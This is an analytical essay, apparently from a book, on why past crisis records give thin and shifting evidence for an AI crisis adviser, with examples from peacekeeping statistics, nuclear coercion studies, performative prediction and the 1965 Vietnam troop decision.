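Advice in a crisis is often a sequence of steps, such as a private warning, then a partial mobilisation, then an offer through a back channel. Suppose a decision-support agent recommends a five-step plan, and past leaders took the recommended action with probability 0.25 at each step. On average, one crisis in 1,024 (0.25⁵) would then have followed the whole plan.

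In a record of 500 crises, about 125 would match the first step of a five-step plan, 31 the first two, eight the first three and two the first four. The expected number matching all five is about 0.5. There is a 61 per cent chance that the record contains no example of the plan and a 30 per cent chance that it contains exactly one.

The problem shows up in importance sampling, a standard way to score a new policy on old data. It weights each case by the probability of its actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. A crisis gets a weight of 1,024 if it followed the plan at every step and zero otherwise. If only one crisis out of 500 followed the plan, and it ended well, the estimated success rate is 1,024/500, or 205 per cent. Analysts can rescale the weights to keep the estimate from exceeding 100 per cent, but the estimate is then 100 per cent if that one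 crisis ended well and zero if it ended badly.

Offline Q-learning compensates for the small number of crises by joining the first step of one crisis to the second step of another, which leaves about 125 examples of each step. This works only if the recorded situation at each step includes everything about the earlier moves that still matters. Otherwise the algorithm treats a mobilisation that followed a private warning as the same event as one that came without warning.

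### Fifteen rounds of talks in the same war

Some records look large because they count the same conflict many times. Confman, the Vienna team's mediation dataset, has 5,066 attempts from only 333 conflicts, or about 15.2 per conflict.

Survey statisticians handle this with a correlation ρ (rho), which measures how alike two outcomes from the same group are. At zero, two attempts in one war are no more alike than attempts in different wars, and at 1 they always end the same way. With *m* attempts in each conflict, the equivalent number of independent cases is

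n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If we assume, for illustration, that the correlation ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 14.2 × 0.3 = 5.26, and the 5,066 attempts carry about as much information as 960 independent ones.

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,066 |
| 0.1 | 2,090 |
| 0.3 | 960 |
| 1 | 333 |

If the correlation between attempts in the same conflict is 0.3, the margin of error around a success rate of 50 per cent grows from 1.4 percentage points to 3.2. The formula assumes that every conflict has the same number of attempts. If a few long wars account for a large share of the attempts, the equivalent number of independent attempts is even smaller.

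The loss is worst for factors that stay the same throughout a war, such as the distance between the capitals, because the record effectively has only 333 cases for them. Repeated rounds are more useful for studying tactics that mediators changed from one round to the next, because an analyst can compare rounds within the same war. But a mediator may have changed tactics because the war had changed.

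### Testing whether a question lies within the data

The cases that do exist may also be nothing like the choice a leader faces. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) proposes a way to check this before fitting any model. It gives the example of a linear model which finds that one more year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income. The same model implies that 50 more years would add $50,000. A computer can calculate both figures, and the usual confidence interval for each assumes that the model is right.

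Suppose the record covers values of *X* between 1 and 2, and we are choosing between two models of the outcome, Y = 3X − 2 and Y = X². They agree at both ends of that range and never differ by more than 0.25 in between, so nobody could tell from noisy data which is better. But at X = 6, the first predicts 16 and the second predicts 36.

In King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, this becomes a theorem. If two models, g₁ and g₂, agree at some central point in the data, then at any other point *x*

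|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from x to that point

where L₁ and L₂ are limits on how steep each model can be. The theorem puts a ceiling on disagreement, and the ceiling rises with distance. Two models may still agree far from the data, but the data no longer give them any reason to.

King and Zeng count a situation as outside the recorded cases if it lies outside their *convex hull*. With one variable, the hull is the range between the lowest and highest recorded values. With two, they compare it to a rubber band around nails in a cork board. With any number of variables, a situation lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded cases, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Their software searches for such weights and does not require data on how any case ended.

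The test is stricter than it sounds because the action counts as one of the variables. Suppose leaders in the record offered talks in crises of severity 1 to 5 and issued ultimatums in crises of severity 6 to 10, and a user asks about an ultimatum at severity 3. The record has many ultimatums and many crises at severity 3. But a weighted average of past cases can represent an ultimatum only if every case in it is an ultimatum, and those cases must average at least 6 in severity. The question is therefore outside the hull, and any answer comes from the model's assumptions.

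A point can lie inside the hull but far from every case, like the middle of a ring. So King and Zeng also count the nearby cases. They measure the difference between two cases on each variable as a fraction of that variable's range, then average the fractions. In the data they examined, "nearby" meant an average difference of about a tenth.

They tried both checks on data about countries and their governments. The question of what would have happened had Poland become an autocracy in 1990 was inside the hull, because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland, but the same question about Canada in 1996 was outside it. When they switched each full democracy to autocracy and each autocracy to full democracy, one at a time, only 28.4 per cent of 5,814 country-years stayed inside the hull. Political scientists had been estimating the effects of democracy from data like these for decades.

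A question that passes the test can still get a wrong answer, because the hull is built only from recorded variables. The airline in the earlier example had charged each price on 100 days, so its question about raising prices was well within the data, but the answer it got from the data was still wrong.

### The argument over UN peacekeeping

King and Zeng's most detailed example was a 2000 study of civil wars since 1945, in which Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis offered guidelines for the UN's strategy. One of the study's models concerned multidimensional peacekeeping, in which a mission also takes on civilian work such as overseeing elections and reforming institutions. According to this model, such missions multiplied the odds of successful peacebuilding by 23. Seven of the 122 wars in the model had such a mission.

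For each war, King and Zeng changed only whether there was a UN mission. None of the 122 resulting hypothetical cases lay inside the convex hull of the data, and on average only 1.3 per cent of the actual wars were close to each one. Part of the reason is that the parties had signed a peace treaty in all seven wars with a mission, but in only about 20 per cent of the others, so the data included no mission in a war without a treaty.

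They then made one change to the model, allowing the effect of a mission to depend on how long the war had lasted. In the original model, a mission adds 3.135 to the logarithm of the odds of success, whatever the war's length. In the modified model, it adds 0.262 plus 0.037 for each month of war. When converted back into odds, these coefficients lead to very different advice.

| Length of war | Mission multiplies odds by (original) | Mission multiplies odds by (modified) |
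|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 23 | 2 |
| 5 years | 23 | 12 |
| 10 years | 23 | about 110 |

In the original model, UN missions raise the probability of success most in short wars, while in the modified model they raise it little in short wars and most after about ten years of fighting. Yet the two models made nearly the same predictions for the wars as they actually happened, differing markedly in only six. When King and Zeng reversed each war's entry for whether it had a UN mission, the two sets of predictions were almost unrelated. Where the original model gave a 50 per cent chance of success, the modified model's predictions ranged from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent.

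Sambanis and Doyle replied in *No Easy Choices* (2007). King and Zeng, their opponents in the exchange, quote them at length in a rejoinder, *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*. Sambanis and Doyle said that they had never based their conclusions on this one model, that the added term was not statistically significant, and that the hull test performs badly in small data sets. They also stood by their findings because they had gathered the data, visited the countries and talked to the policymakers.

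Each side chose the significance test that suited it. King and Zeng cite a p-value of 0.001 for the added term, from a method that allows for related wars. Sambanis and Doyle used a likelihood-ratio test that doesn't allow for them. The published log-likelihoods, −45.649 and −44.902, give a statistic of 2 × 0.747 = 1.49, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance, so Sambanis and Doyle are right by their own test. But this doesn't justify the original model, because with only seven missions to go on, failing to detect an effect of war length is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

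The complaint about small data sets is stronger. Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, ran simulations in which the tests often flagged a risk of extrapolation where there was none, especially when there were few cases relative to variables. King and Zeng had already argued that size alone does not determine whether a question requires extrapolation. They drew 122 cases at random from a survey experiment on attitudes to trade, and 78.7 per cent of the questions fell inside the hull. Their later response, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accepts that the measures may be too conservative if the critics' modelling assumptions hold, but objects that the check is meant to avoid taking such assumptions on trust.

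The critics seem to be largely right about the hull for the peacekeeping data. Three points span at most a flat triangle, and seven points span at most six dimensions. The model has ten control variables, so the hull of the seven wars with missions is infinitely thin, and almost no other war could fall on it, however similar it was. The 115 wars without a mission were therefore almost certain to fail the test.

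Two of King and Zeng's findings do not depend on the hull. No war without a treaty had a mission, and two models that fit the past almost equally well give different answers about where to send the next one. These findings are enough to make the figure of 23 unsafe as a guide to action. They do not show that peacekeeping fails, since missions help in both models, and King and Zeng take no position on whether Sambanis and Doyle's fieldwork should outweigh the statistics. Later work using matching found that, in conflicts after the Cold War, UN missions helped to keep the peace once a war was over but had no detectable effect while it was still going on.

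Sambanis and Doyle also noted that the easiest way to pass the hull test is to drop variables. King and Zeng replied that this would bring back the bias from omitted factors. Both points are correct, and anyone who builds a crisis adviser faces both problems. The ICB's full data sets cover 512 crises and have more than 200 variables. If a system uses all of the variables, almost every new crisis will fall outside the data. Using only five would put most new crises inside, but the system would then miss whatever the rest recorded.

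Theory can sometimes answer questions that past cases don't cover. James Morrow, another commentator on the original article, recalled a friend working out what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. There were no data from anything like such a world, but the answer was credible because relativity is so well supported. No theory of crisis bargaining is as well supported. Even in Gartzke's simple model, the predicted chance of war depends on costs that nobody can measure well.

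### Do larger nuclear arsenals win crises?

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical articles on nuclear weapons and coercion that seemed to contradict each other. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win a crisis. Kroenig argued that such a state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) found that threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states.

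| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear-armed states | More than 200 threats, 1918–2001, by states with and without nuclear weapons |
| Data set | ICB | Militarized Compellent Threats, which Sechser built |
| Advantage tested | Having more nuclear weapons than the opponent | Having nuclear weapons |
| What counts as success | The state achieves its goals in the crisis | The target gives in to a demand |

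Much of the contradiction comes from the last row. A state makes a *compellent* threat to get the other side to change what it is doing, and a deterrent threat to keep it from acting in the first place. *Militarized Compellent Threats*, the article that introduced Sechser's data, explains that he designed them to cover compellent threats because researchers had concentrated on deterrent ones. A state can therefore win a crisis in Kroenig's data by holding its ground, without making a demand that belongs in Sechser's.

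In an invented set of 20 crises, the better-armed state defends the status quo in 14 and succeeds in 11 of them. It makes a demand in the other six and succeeds in two. It therefore wins 13 of the 20 crises, or 65 per cent, but only a third of its demands work. An analyst who studied all 20 crises would report that superiority goes with victory, while one who studied only the six demands would report that it does not help. Sechser and Fuhrmann themselves allow that nuclear weapons may be useful for deterrence.

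Kroenig (2013) rejected this charitable explanation in a debate on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that Sechser's data set was new, untested and probably faulty. In the main results, neither side's nuclear weapons, nor the balance of conventional forces, nor the stakes had a significant effect on whether threats worked. In 10 of 29 models in the online appendix, the challenger's nuclear weapons significantly reduced its chance of success. Kroenig thought it absurd that being weaker should help a state coerce others, and concluded that the coding must favour weak states.

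A surprising result is poor evidence of bad coding. One reader of the blog suggested that weak states may make threats only when they are likely to succeed. Kroenig answered that Sechser and Fuhrmann had checked for selection effects, and their abstract says the finding holds after accounting for possible ones. But such corrections rest on their own assumptions, as the peacekeeping argument shows. Fearon's work also gives a reason to expect odd results from any list of threats, since targets that would obviously yield to a strong state may do so before it threatens them.

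Kroenig's 52 observations also provide less evidence than 52 independent ones would. They come from 20 crises, and when one side of a crisis achieves its goals, the other usually fails. With so few crises, a single coding decision can determine whether the result is statistically significant. If the better-armed state won 15 of the 20, the result would differ significantly from a coin toss (p = 0.04), but if it won 14, it would not (p = 0.12). Historians have changed their minds about whether Cuba in 1962 was an American victory or a lucky draw, and recoding that one crisis would be enough to make this difference. Kroenig reports that his finding holds in many alternative tests, including one on a sample of all states, but tests that keep the same crises and outcome codes cannot reveal a problem with either.

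Later research has not settled the dispute over nuclear superiority. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical work on crises, disputes and threats as conflicting, while much of the case-study literature finds little benefit in superiority beyond the ability to retaliate. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the inconsistency to differences in how crises work. Because of these differences, an average across crises depends on which ones researchers include and how they code and model them.

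Downes and Glaser suggest in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both camps have neglected how states get into crises. When states could have backed out beforehand, those that stay in tend to be well matched in commitment and capability. The outcome then depends on signals sent during the crisis, so nobody can predict it from what was known at the start. If they are right, counting warheads more carefully will not improve forecasts of such crises.

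A system trained on Kroenig's cases might advise a president with the larger arsenal to press harder, while one trained on Sechser and Fuhrmann's would give the arsenal no weight when the president makes a demand. Either system would give the president a confident recommendation, and the difference would come from a choice of data set that an engineer may have made years earlier.

### Learning from one event or fewer

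Organisations that cannot wait for a large sample of events have to learn from a few. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, gives examples such as airlines, which have few fatal accidents, and armies, which seldom fight. It describes two ways to get more from a short history. An organisation can study each event in more detail, collecting several people's interpretations of it. It can also add events that almost happened, such as near-collisions between aircraft, and imagined events, as in a war game.

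Studying a single event works well for learning what is possible. One false warning of a missile attack proves that a warning system can fail in that way, and engineers can fix the fault without knowing how often it would have recurred. A single crisis also contains hundreds of smaller events, such as late orders or messages the other side misread, and an organisation can learn from those even if it never has another crisis like it.

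Near misses help less with the risk of the disaster itself. That risk is a product:

P(nuclear use) = P(near miss) × P(nuclear use | near miss)

Suppose five of 20 crises included a near miss. Analysts could then roughly estimate the chance that a crisis produces a near miss, and might learn which precautions reduce it. But they would have only five cases from which to estimate the chance that a near miss leads to nuclear use. Because none of the five did, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent.

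March and his colleagues recognised that near misses are ambiguous as well. A pilot who narrowly avoids a collision has shown both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. The Cuban Missile Crisis can likewise be read as showing that nuclear war is a real danger and that leaders can avoid it.

Simulated crises are easy to overrate because it is possible to generate so many of them. A computer can play out 10,000 nuclear crises in an afternoon. If its designer has assumed a 1 per cent risk of nuclear use, about 100 of them will end in nuclear use. The resulting estimate will have a very small margin of error, but the designer will have learned nothing about whether 1 per cent was right. The runs may still turn up a sequence of moves that no planner had thought of. Planners can then check whether each move could really happen, which is a better use of the simulation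 than counting how often it ended in war.

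## Why lessons expire when conditions and players change

Going further back in time to make up for having too few crises adds cases whose lessons may no longer apply. Leaders in 1938 had no nuclear weapons or satellites, so an ultimatum that worked then might not work now. The KGB's VRYAN model, whose weights came from the Second World War, is an extreme case of this problem.

A lesson from past crises can expire because conditions change for unrelated reasons, as they did when states built nuclear weapons or when the Soviet Union collapsed. It can also expire because the players adapt, either because they have studied the same history or because they have noticed how a government that follows the lesson behaves. Analysts can look for changed conditions in old data, but they can't find opponents' reactions to a new adviser there, because opponents start reacting only when a government begins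 to take its advice.

A policy can still work after some changes in conditions. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) distinguishes a change in the mix of situations, P(x), from a change in how actions lead to outcomes, P(Y | x, a). If border disputes become rarer and cyberattacks more common, the best response to each stays the same, although a record with few cyberattacks will be a poor guide to them. But if threats stop working against the same kind of opponent in the same kind of dispute, the best action may change. This second kind of change, called non-stationarity, is much harder to deal with.

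### Do the causes of war change between eras?

Early studies from the Correlates of War project, which has gathered data on international conflict since 1963, found that the causes of war differed substantially between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The project's scholars later looked for one general model because they did not want to divide history into periods after seeing the results. In *Theme and Variations*, Jenke and Gelpi (2017) tested whether a single model was plausible by fitting models to some cases and measuring how well they predicted others (out-of-sample cross-validation). If the same causes operated throughout, a model fitted to one era should predict another era about as well as it predicts unseen cases from its own. They concluded that the causal model of war changes substantially between eras, and they urged particular care with findings from the Cold War. The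 Cold War covers about 45 of the 104 years in the ICB data.

*Ripples from the Waves?* examined democracy, democratisation and interstate war from 1816 to 1992, and found that their effects on one another depended on the period and region sampled. The Vienna team also got different decision trees when it split its mediation data into cases from before and after the end of the Cold War.

An AI crisis adviser could pass an honest test on recent years and still fail in the years that follow. A model of instability within countries had a similar problem. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues used data from 1955 to 2003 to build a simple model that distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead, with over 80 per cent accuracy. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the model in *The Future is a Moving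 Target* and found that its predictive power had peaked in 1995–2004, the same years the original study had used for its out-of-sample test. It did relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline, and models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict had similar trouble.

There is a serious case that the risk of large wars has not changed, though, because they come so irregularly that a long quiet period may be luck. If they arrived at random, once every eight years on average, a 64-year period would still have a 19 per cent chance of containing five or fewer instead of the expected eight. Five in 64 years is one every 12.8 years, the post-war rate reported in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). In the paper's simulations of future wars, which assumed that nothing had changed since the nineteenth century, the post-war pattern would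 have to last about another 100 years before it stood out clearly from chance.

This result limits how much the world can have changed, but it does not show that old lessons still hold. A test that needs another century to detect a change is weak evidence that no change occurred. The number of wars can also stay the same while the effects of actions change, for example if threats become more effective as disputes become more common. According to the study, its results are consistent with real changes in the international system.

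Researchers who find a break disagree about when it came. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), which found that wars had not become more severe despite strong population growth, lists 1950 and 1965 as candidate dates for a break in interstate wars. Studies of a broader set of wars also point to about 1950, with the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as other candidates. A designer who wants to train only on the current era therefore has to choose when it began. At the ICB's average rate of about five crises a year, starting in 1950 would leave roughly 350 crises to train on, compared with about 140 if the data started in 1994.

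The causes of crisis outcomes may well be the same in every era, with models failing only because they omitted a factor such as nuclear weapons. Adding the missing factor might then give one model that works in every era, but this helps an adviser only if the record contains enough cases with and without that factor to estimate its effect.

### Three hundred old cases or twenty new ones

An invented example shows what the choice of starting date costs. Leaders took a certain action in 300 crises before some great change in world politics, and it succeeded in 90 of them, or 30 per cent. Since the change they have taken it 20 times, and it has succeeded in 12, or 60 per cent. Pooling all the cases gives

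(90 + 12) / (300 + 20) = 31.9%

with a margin of error of about 5 points. Using only the new cases gives 60 per cent, but the margin is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.21

or 21 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 81 per cent. The pooled figure looks far more precise, but if the action really does work 60 per cent of the time now, it is precisely wrong. If the alternative is an action that works 45 per cent of the time, the pooled figure rules out the better choice, while the new cases favour it without settling the matter.

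An analyst can compromise by giving the old cases less weight. The best weight depends on how far success rates typically move between eras. Call this typical change *D*. The standard errors are about 11 points for the new cases and 2.6 for the old ones, and the weight on the new rate that minimises the average squared error is

(2.6² + D²) / (11² + 2.6² + D²)

| Assumed typical change *D* | Weight on the new rate | Estimated success rate |
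|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 32% |
| 5 points | 21% | 36% |
| 10 points | 47% | 44% |
| 20 points | 77% | 53% |
| 30 points | 88% | 56% |

The answer ranges from 32 to 56 per cent, depending on a number the analyst has to supply. In this example the data provide some evidence of a change, because a 30-point gap would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons if nothing had changed. But a system that compares a hundred actions across several possible starting dates will probably find gaps that large by chance. If the action had instead succeeded in nine of the 20 new cases, the apparent change of 15 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, but it could still be large enough to change the advice.

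Waiting for more data takes too long. To cut the margin to 10 points, the analyst needs about 92 new cases. If five crises occur each year and leaders take this action in one of them, the remaining 72 cases will take 72 years to arrive, and conditions may well have changed again by then.

### Analysts who expected continuity

In December 1983, the Senior Review Panel of the US Director of Central Intelligence studied the judgments that had preceded major forecasting failures. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quoted the panel at length in its 1990 report on the Soviet war scare. The panel found that each failed estimate had "involved historical discontinuity" and an outcome that seemed unlikely at first. It judged continuity and precedent to be "of marginal, if not counterproductive value" in such situations. It said that too many analyses had dealt with single incidents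 rather than the processes behind them. It also said that analysts were addicted to forecasting a single outcome and had no model for coping with improbable ones.

The Board thought that analysts had repeated these mistakes with Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983. NATO held the exercise every year to practise its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet intelligence had watched earlier ones without much alarm. This time the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on alert, which the Board called unprecedented. American analysts judged the reaction unusual but not militarily significant. The record of earlier exercises would have supported them, because NATO was doing roughly what it had always done. But Soviet leaders, the Board believed, had come to fear that the United States might launch a first strike under cover of a routine exercise.

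The panel looked only at failures, so its finding is less damning than it sounds. If analysts always predict continuity, and continuity holds in 90 cases out of 100, all ten of their failures will involve a discontinuity. Anyone who reviews only those ten will conclude that precedent is useless, even though it was a good guide in the other 90. The finding still matters for crisis advice because the ten may include the cases where a mistake does the most harm. A system trained to minimise its average error will also learn to predict continuity, since that is usually right.

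### A rule that fails because leaders follow it

A government can also make a lesson expire by acting on it. In an invented record of 100 threats, 90 came from governments that were ready to fight and ten were bluffs. The target of a threat cannot tell which is which. Giving in costs it 10, while a war would cost it some amount between 0 and 40, with all amounts equally likely across targets. If *s* is the share of threats that the target believes to be genuine, it gives in when *s* times its cost of war is more than 10. The success rate of threats is therefore

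1 − 10 / (40 × s)

With *s* at 0.9, threats succeed 72 per cent of the time. A system trained on this record reports that threats work, and governments that don't intend to fight start making threats.

| Stage | Genuine threats | Bluffs | Share targets believe genuine | Success rate | Genuine threats that end in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old record | 90 | 10 | 90% | 72% | 25 |
| Governments adopt the rule | 90 | 90 | 90% | 72% | 25 |
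| Targets notice | 90 | 90 | 50% | 50% | 45 |
| Bluffing no longer pays | 90 | 150 | 37.5% | 33% | 60 |

In the second row, the targets have not yet noticed the extra bluffs. Of the 180 threats now made, 72 per cent still succeed, so the new data seem to confirm the rule, and an evaluation at this point would be favourable. Then some bluffs fail in public, targets become more sceptical, and the success rate falls to 50 per cent.

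Even so, governments keep bluffing. If a bluff gains 10 when it works and loses 5 when it fails, as in the earlier example of audience costs, bluffing brings an average gain until its success rate drops to one third. By then there are 150 bluffs. The governments that meant their threats suffer most, because targets now resist 60 of their 90 threats instead of 25, and each of those 60 ends in war.

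Real governments differ from this model in ways that could slow or stop the process. Targets can often tell serious opponents from bluffers by their alliances and troop movements, and one government's use of an adviser may be too small a part of world politics for anyone to notice. The effect would be stronger if many governments bought similar systems trained on the same crises, or if an opponent obtained the system and could predict its recommendations.

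### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists worried about this kind of feedback long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. A forecast can make itself come true, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. It can also defeat itself, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted light traffic. Machine learning researchers study such effects under the name *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a loop in which someone optimises a model and deploying it changes the data.

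In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously, without sudden jumps. In an invented crisis, the risk of war is 10 per cent if nobody issues a forecast. Public warnings frighten both sides into mobilising, so a forecast of *f* leads to an actual risk of

R(f) = 0.1 + 0.8 × f

A forecast of 10 per cent is too low, because publishing it raises the risk to 18 per cent. Only a forecast of 50 per cent matches the risk it produces. A forecaster who publishes that figure will be accurate, but will have made war five times as likely as it would have been without a forecast. Perdomo (2025) concluded more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but that the accurate predictions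 are often undesirable. Scoring a crisis adviser on accuracy alone could therefore reward it for forecasts that help to cause wars.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain when this settles down. Let ε measure how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly a change in the data affects the training objective, and *c* how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones. Under certain technical conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from a stable model by at most

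ε × β / c

If this ratio is 0.5, five rounds of retraining remove about 97 per cent or more of the distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. A video website can retrain every night, but if a crisis adviser needed 100 new crises for each round, five rounds would take about a century.

A *stable* model looks best on the data produced by its own use, though a different model might do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers. The last row of the table of threats is a stable point. Bluffing just breaks even there, so retraining a system on that data would give no reason to change its advice, although the old pattern, with few bluffs, led to far fewer wars.

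Advice that covers several moves is harder still, because an opponent's adaptation changes both the rewards and the situations that come next. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that existing guarantees assume that a small change in policy causes only a small change in the environment. This assumption is hard to verify, and it can fail when opponents choose their best response, since a slight change may lead them to switch to a completely different strategy. Mandal proves that an algorithm can do without the assumption if it alternates between policies and aims only for *local* stability, where no change looks worthwhile when judged by the situations that the current policies lead to. An entirely different sequence of moves might still do better, and Mandal constructs an example in which local stability holds perfectly but every mixture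 of policies leaves such an improvement available. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seeks the policy that performs best after opponents have responded, but according to Mandal such methods need regularity conditions of their own.

### Moving a policy to new conditions

When only the mix of situations has changed, analysts can reweight the old cases to match the new mix. When the same actions now lead to different outcomes, analysts need to know which parts of the old process still hold. Liao and colleagues show how to combine two sources that each share a different part of that process with the present, even if neither resembles the present as a whole.

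For a crisis, the first source might be Cold War threats and the second a set of recent ones. In this invented case, Cold War targets conceded 80 per cent of the time when they believed a threat and 20 per cent when they did not. Recent records show that targets now believe 40 per cent of threats, compared with 70 per cent then. The estimated success rate today is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

whereas the Cold War rate was 62 per cent. The method is sensible, and it uses old data without assuming that the world has stood still. But it does assume that belief leads to concessions as often as it used to. It also requires someone to record whether each target believed the threat, which governments usually hide. Liao and colleagues can also allow for hidden confounders, but only with suitable instruments or proxies.

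Medical researchers face the same difficulty under much better conditions. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the standard way of applying a trial's results to new patients assumes that similar patients would respond in the same way. The assumption can fail even when the trial was well run, so the paper calculates how far a given violation could change the conclusions. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) warns that a change in standard care can make a model rank patients wrongly even if the new patients look like the old ones. It recommends retraining the model or formally analyzing what carries over, and otherwise using the model only for types of patient on whom the trial provided strong evidence. That last precaution would protect a crisis adviser less than it seems to, because even a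 record of a thousand ultimatums would mislead if ultimatums had since stopped working.

Doctors can also run another trial, but a crisis adviser would have to check its assumptions against recent crises, and it borrowed from the Cold War because recent crises were scarce. If there were 20 recent threats, targets would have believed about eight of them. Even if the true rate of concession to believed threats were still 80 per cent, an estimate from eight cases would have a margin of error of about 28 points, so the check could not rule out a fall to 55 per cent. That fall would cut the estimated success rate of all threats from 44 to 34 per cent. If talks worked 40 per cent of the time, the adviser could not tell whether to recommend threats or talks.

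## How statesmen have misused historical analogies

Statesmen drew lessons from past crises long before computers did, but they often rely on a single case, whereas a statistical system pools hundreds. They often cite the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war, only for a larger war to begin a year later. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) defines a historical analogy as an inference that if two events separated in time agree in one respect, they may also agree in another. For example, a leader sees a dictator seize territory, as Hitler did, and infers that the dictator will try to seize more, which nobody can observe yet.

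### What an analogy does for a leader

Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think, as well as to defend what they have already decided. A leader can use an analogy to judge what kind of situation he faces, how much is at stake and what to do. He can also use it to judge that remedy's chance of success, its morality and its dangers. An analogy sums up all six points in a word or two, while a decision-support agent might need many pages. That suits a president who is short of time, but if he has picked the wrong past case, all six judgments may be wrong together.

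Khong tested this account on the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South. He used newly declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, and concluded that three analogies could account for the decisions: the Korean War, Munich, and Dien Bien Phu, the fortress where Vietnamese communists defeated the French in 1954.

| What the analogy supplies | Korea, 1950–53 | Munich, 1938 | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
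|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Communist North attacks the South | Aggressor tests the democracies | Foreign army fights a nationalist movement |
| Stakes | Containing communism in Asia | A world war | Less than the cost of fighting on |
| Remedy | Send troops | Stand firm early | Negotiate and cut losses |
| Chance of success | Good | Good, if early | Poor |
| Morality | Right to defend a victim | Wrong to appease | Doubtful for a colonial power |
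| Dangers | China enters the war | Delay makes the war bigger | A long war that loses support at home |

Korea matters most to Khong's case because it helps explain the form of the intervention in Vietnam. A general wish to contain communism explains why the United States fought, but it is as consistent with a massive assault on North Vietnam as with the gradual escalation that President Lyndon Johnson chose. In Korea, China had entered the war when American troops approached its border. Anyone with that war in mind would want to intervene, but slowly enough to keep China out.

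### The Cabinet Room, July 1965

The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* record a discussion on 21 July 1965 about adding roughly 100,000 American troops to the 75,000 already in South Vietnam. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, asked whether the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, might avoid battle as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the country's senior military officer, agreed they might, but said constant harassment would make them fight somewhere. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, added that if they did not fight in large units, the South Vietnamese army would have a chance to retake hostile areas. Wheeler and McNamara had an answer whether or not the Viet Cong avoided battle, so the French experience could not count against the plan.

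Ball also used Korea but drew a different lesson from it, which shows that a past case does not by itself determine what people learn from it. He showed Johnson a chart of Korean War casualties and public support, which had levelled off at about 50 per cent, and warned that rising casualties would create pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam. Others remembered the war as a successful defence of an ally, but Ball saw it as a "galling" experience that had worn out the American public.

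Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, said he did not know where the communist world would stop if it found that America would abandon a commitment. Henry Cabot Lodge, whom Johnson had just chosen as ambassador to South Vietnam, then said that staying out, which he compared to "our indolence at Munich", carried the greater risk of a third world war. In an aide's handwritten notes, nobody asks how North Vietnam resembled Nazi Germany, and the next speaker agrees with Lodge about what to do, though the aide may have missed an objection. Johnson later wrote, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, that he too had been convinced that retreat would open the path to World War III.

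McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had examined the French analogy much more closely three weeks earlier, in a memorandum titled *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (Digital History, 1965). He concluded that the two situations were "not fundamentally analogous". He argued that France had been trying to restore colonial rule, while the United States was helping a people who had asked for help. France had also been politically unstable and bitterly divided over the war, whereas a Harris poll had just found that 62 per cent of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam.

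Parts of Bundy's analysis are careful, but it compared France at the end of its war with the United States near the beginning of its own. French opinion had turned after seven years of fighting, so American support in the first months of a large war was no evidence that it would last. Ball's chart addressed this point by showing how casualties had affected support for an earlier American war.

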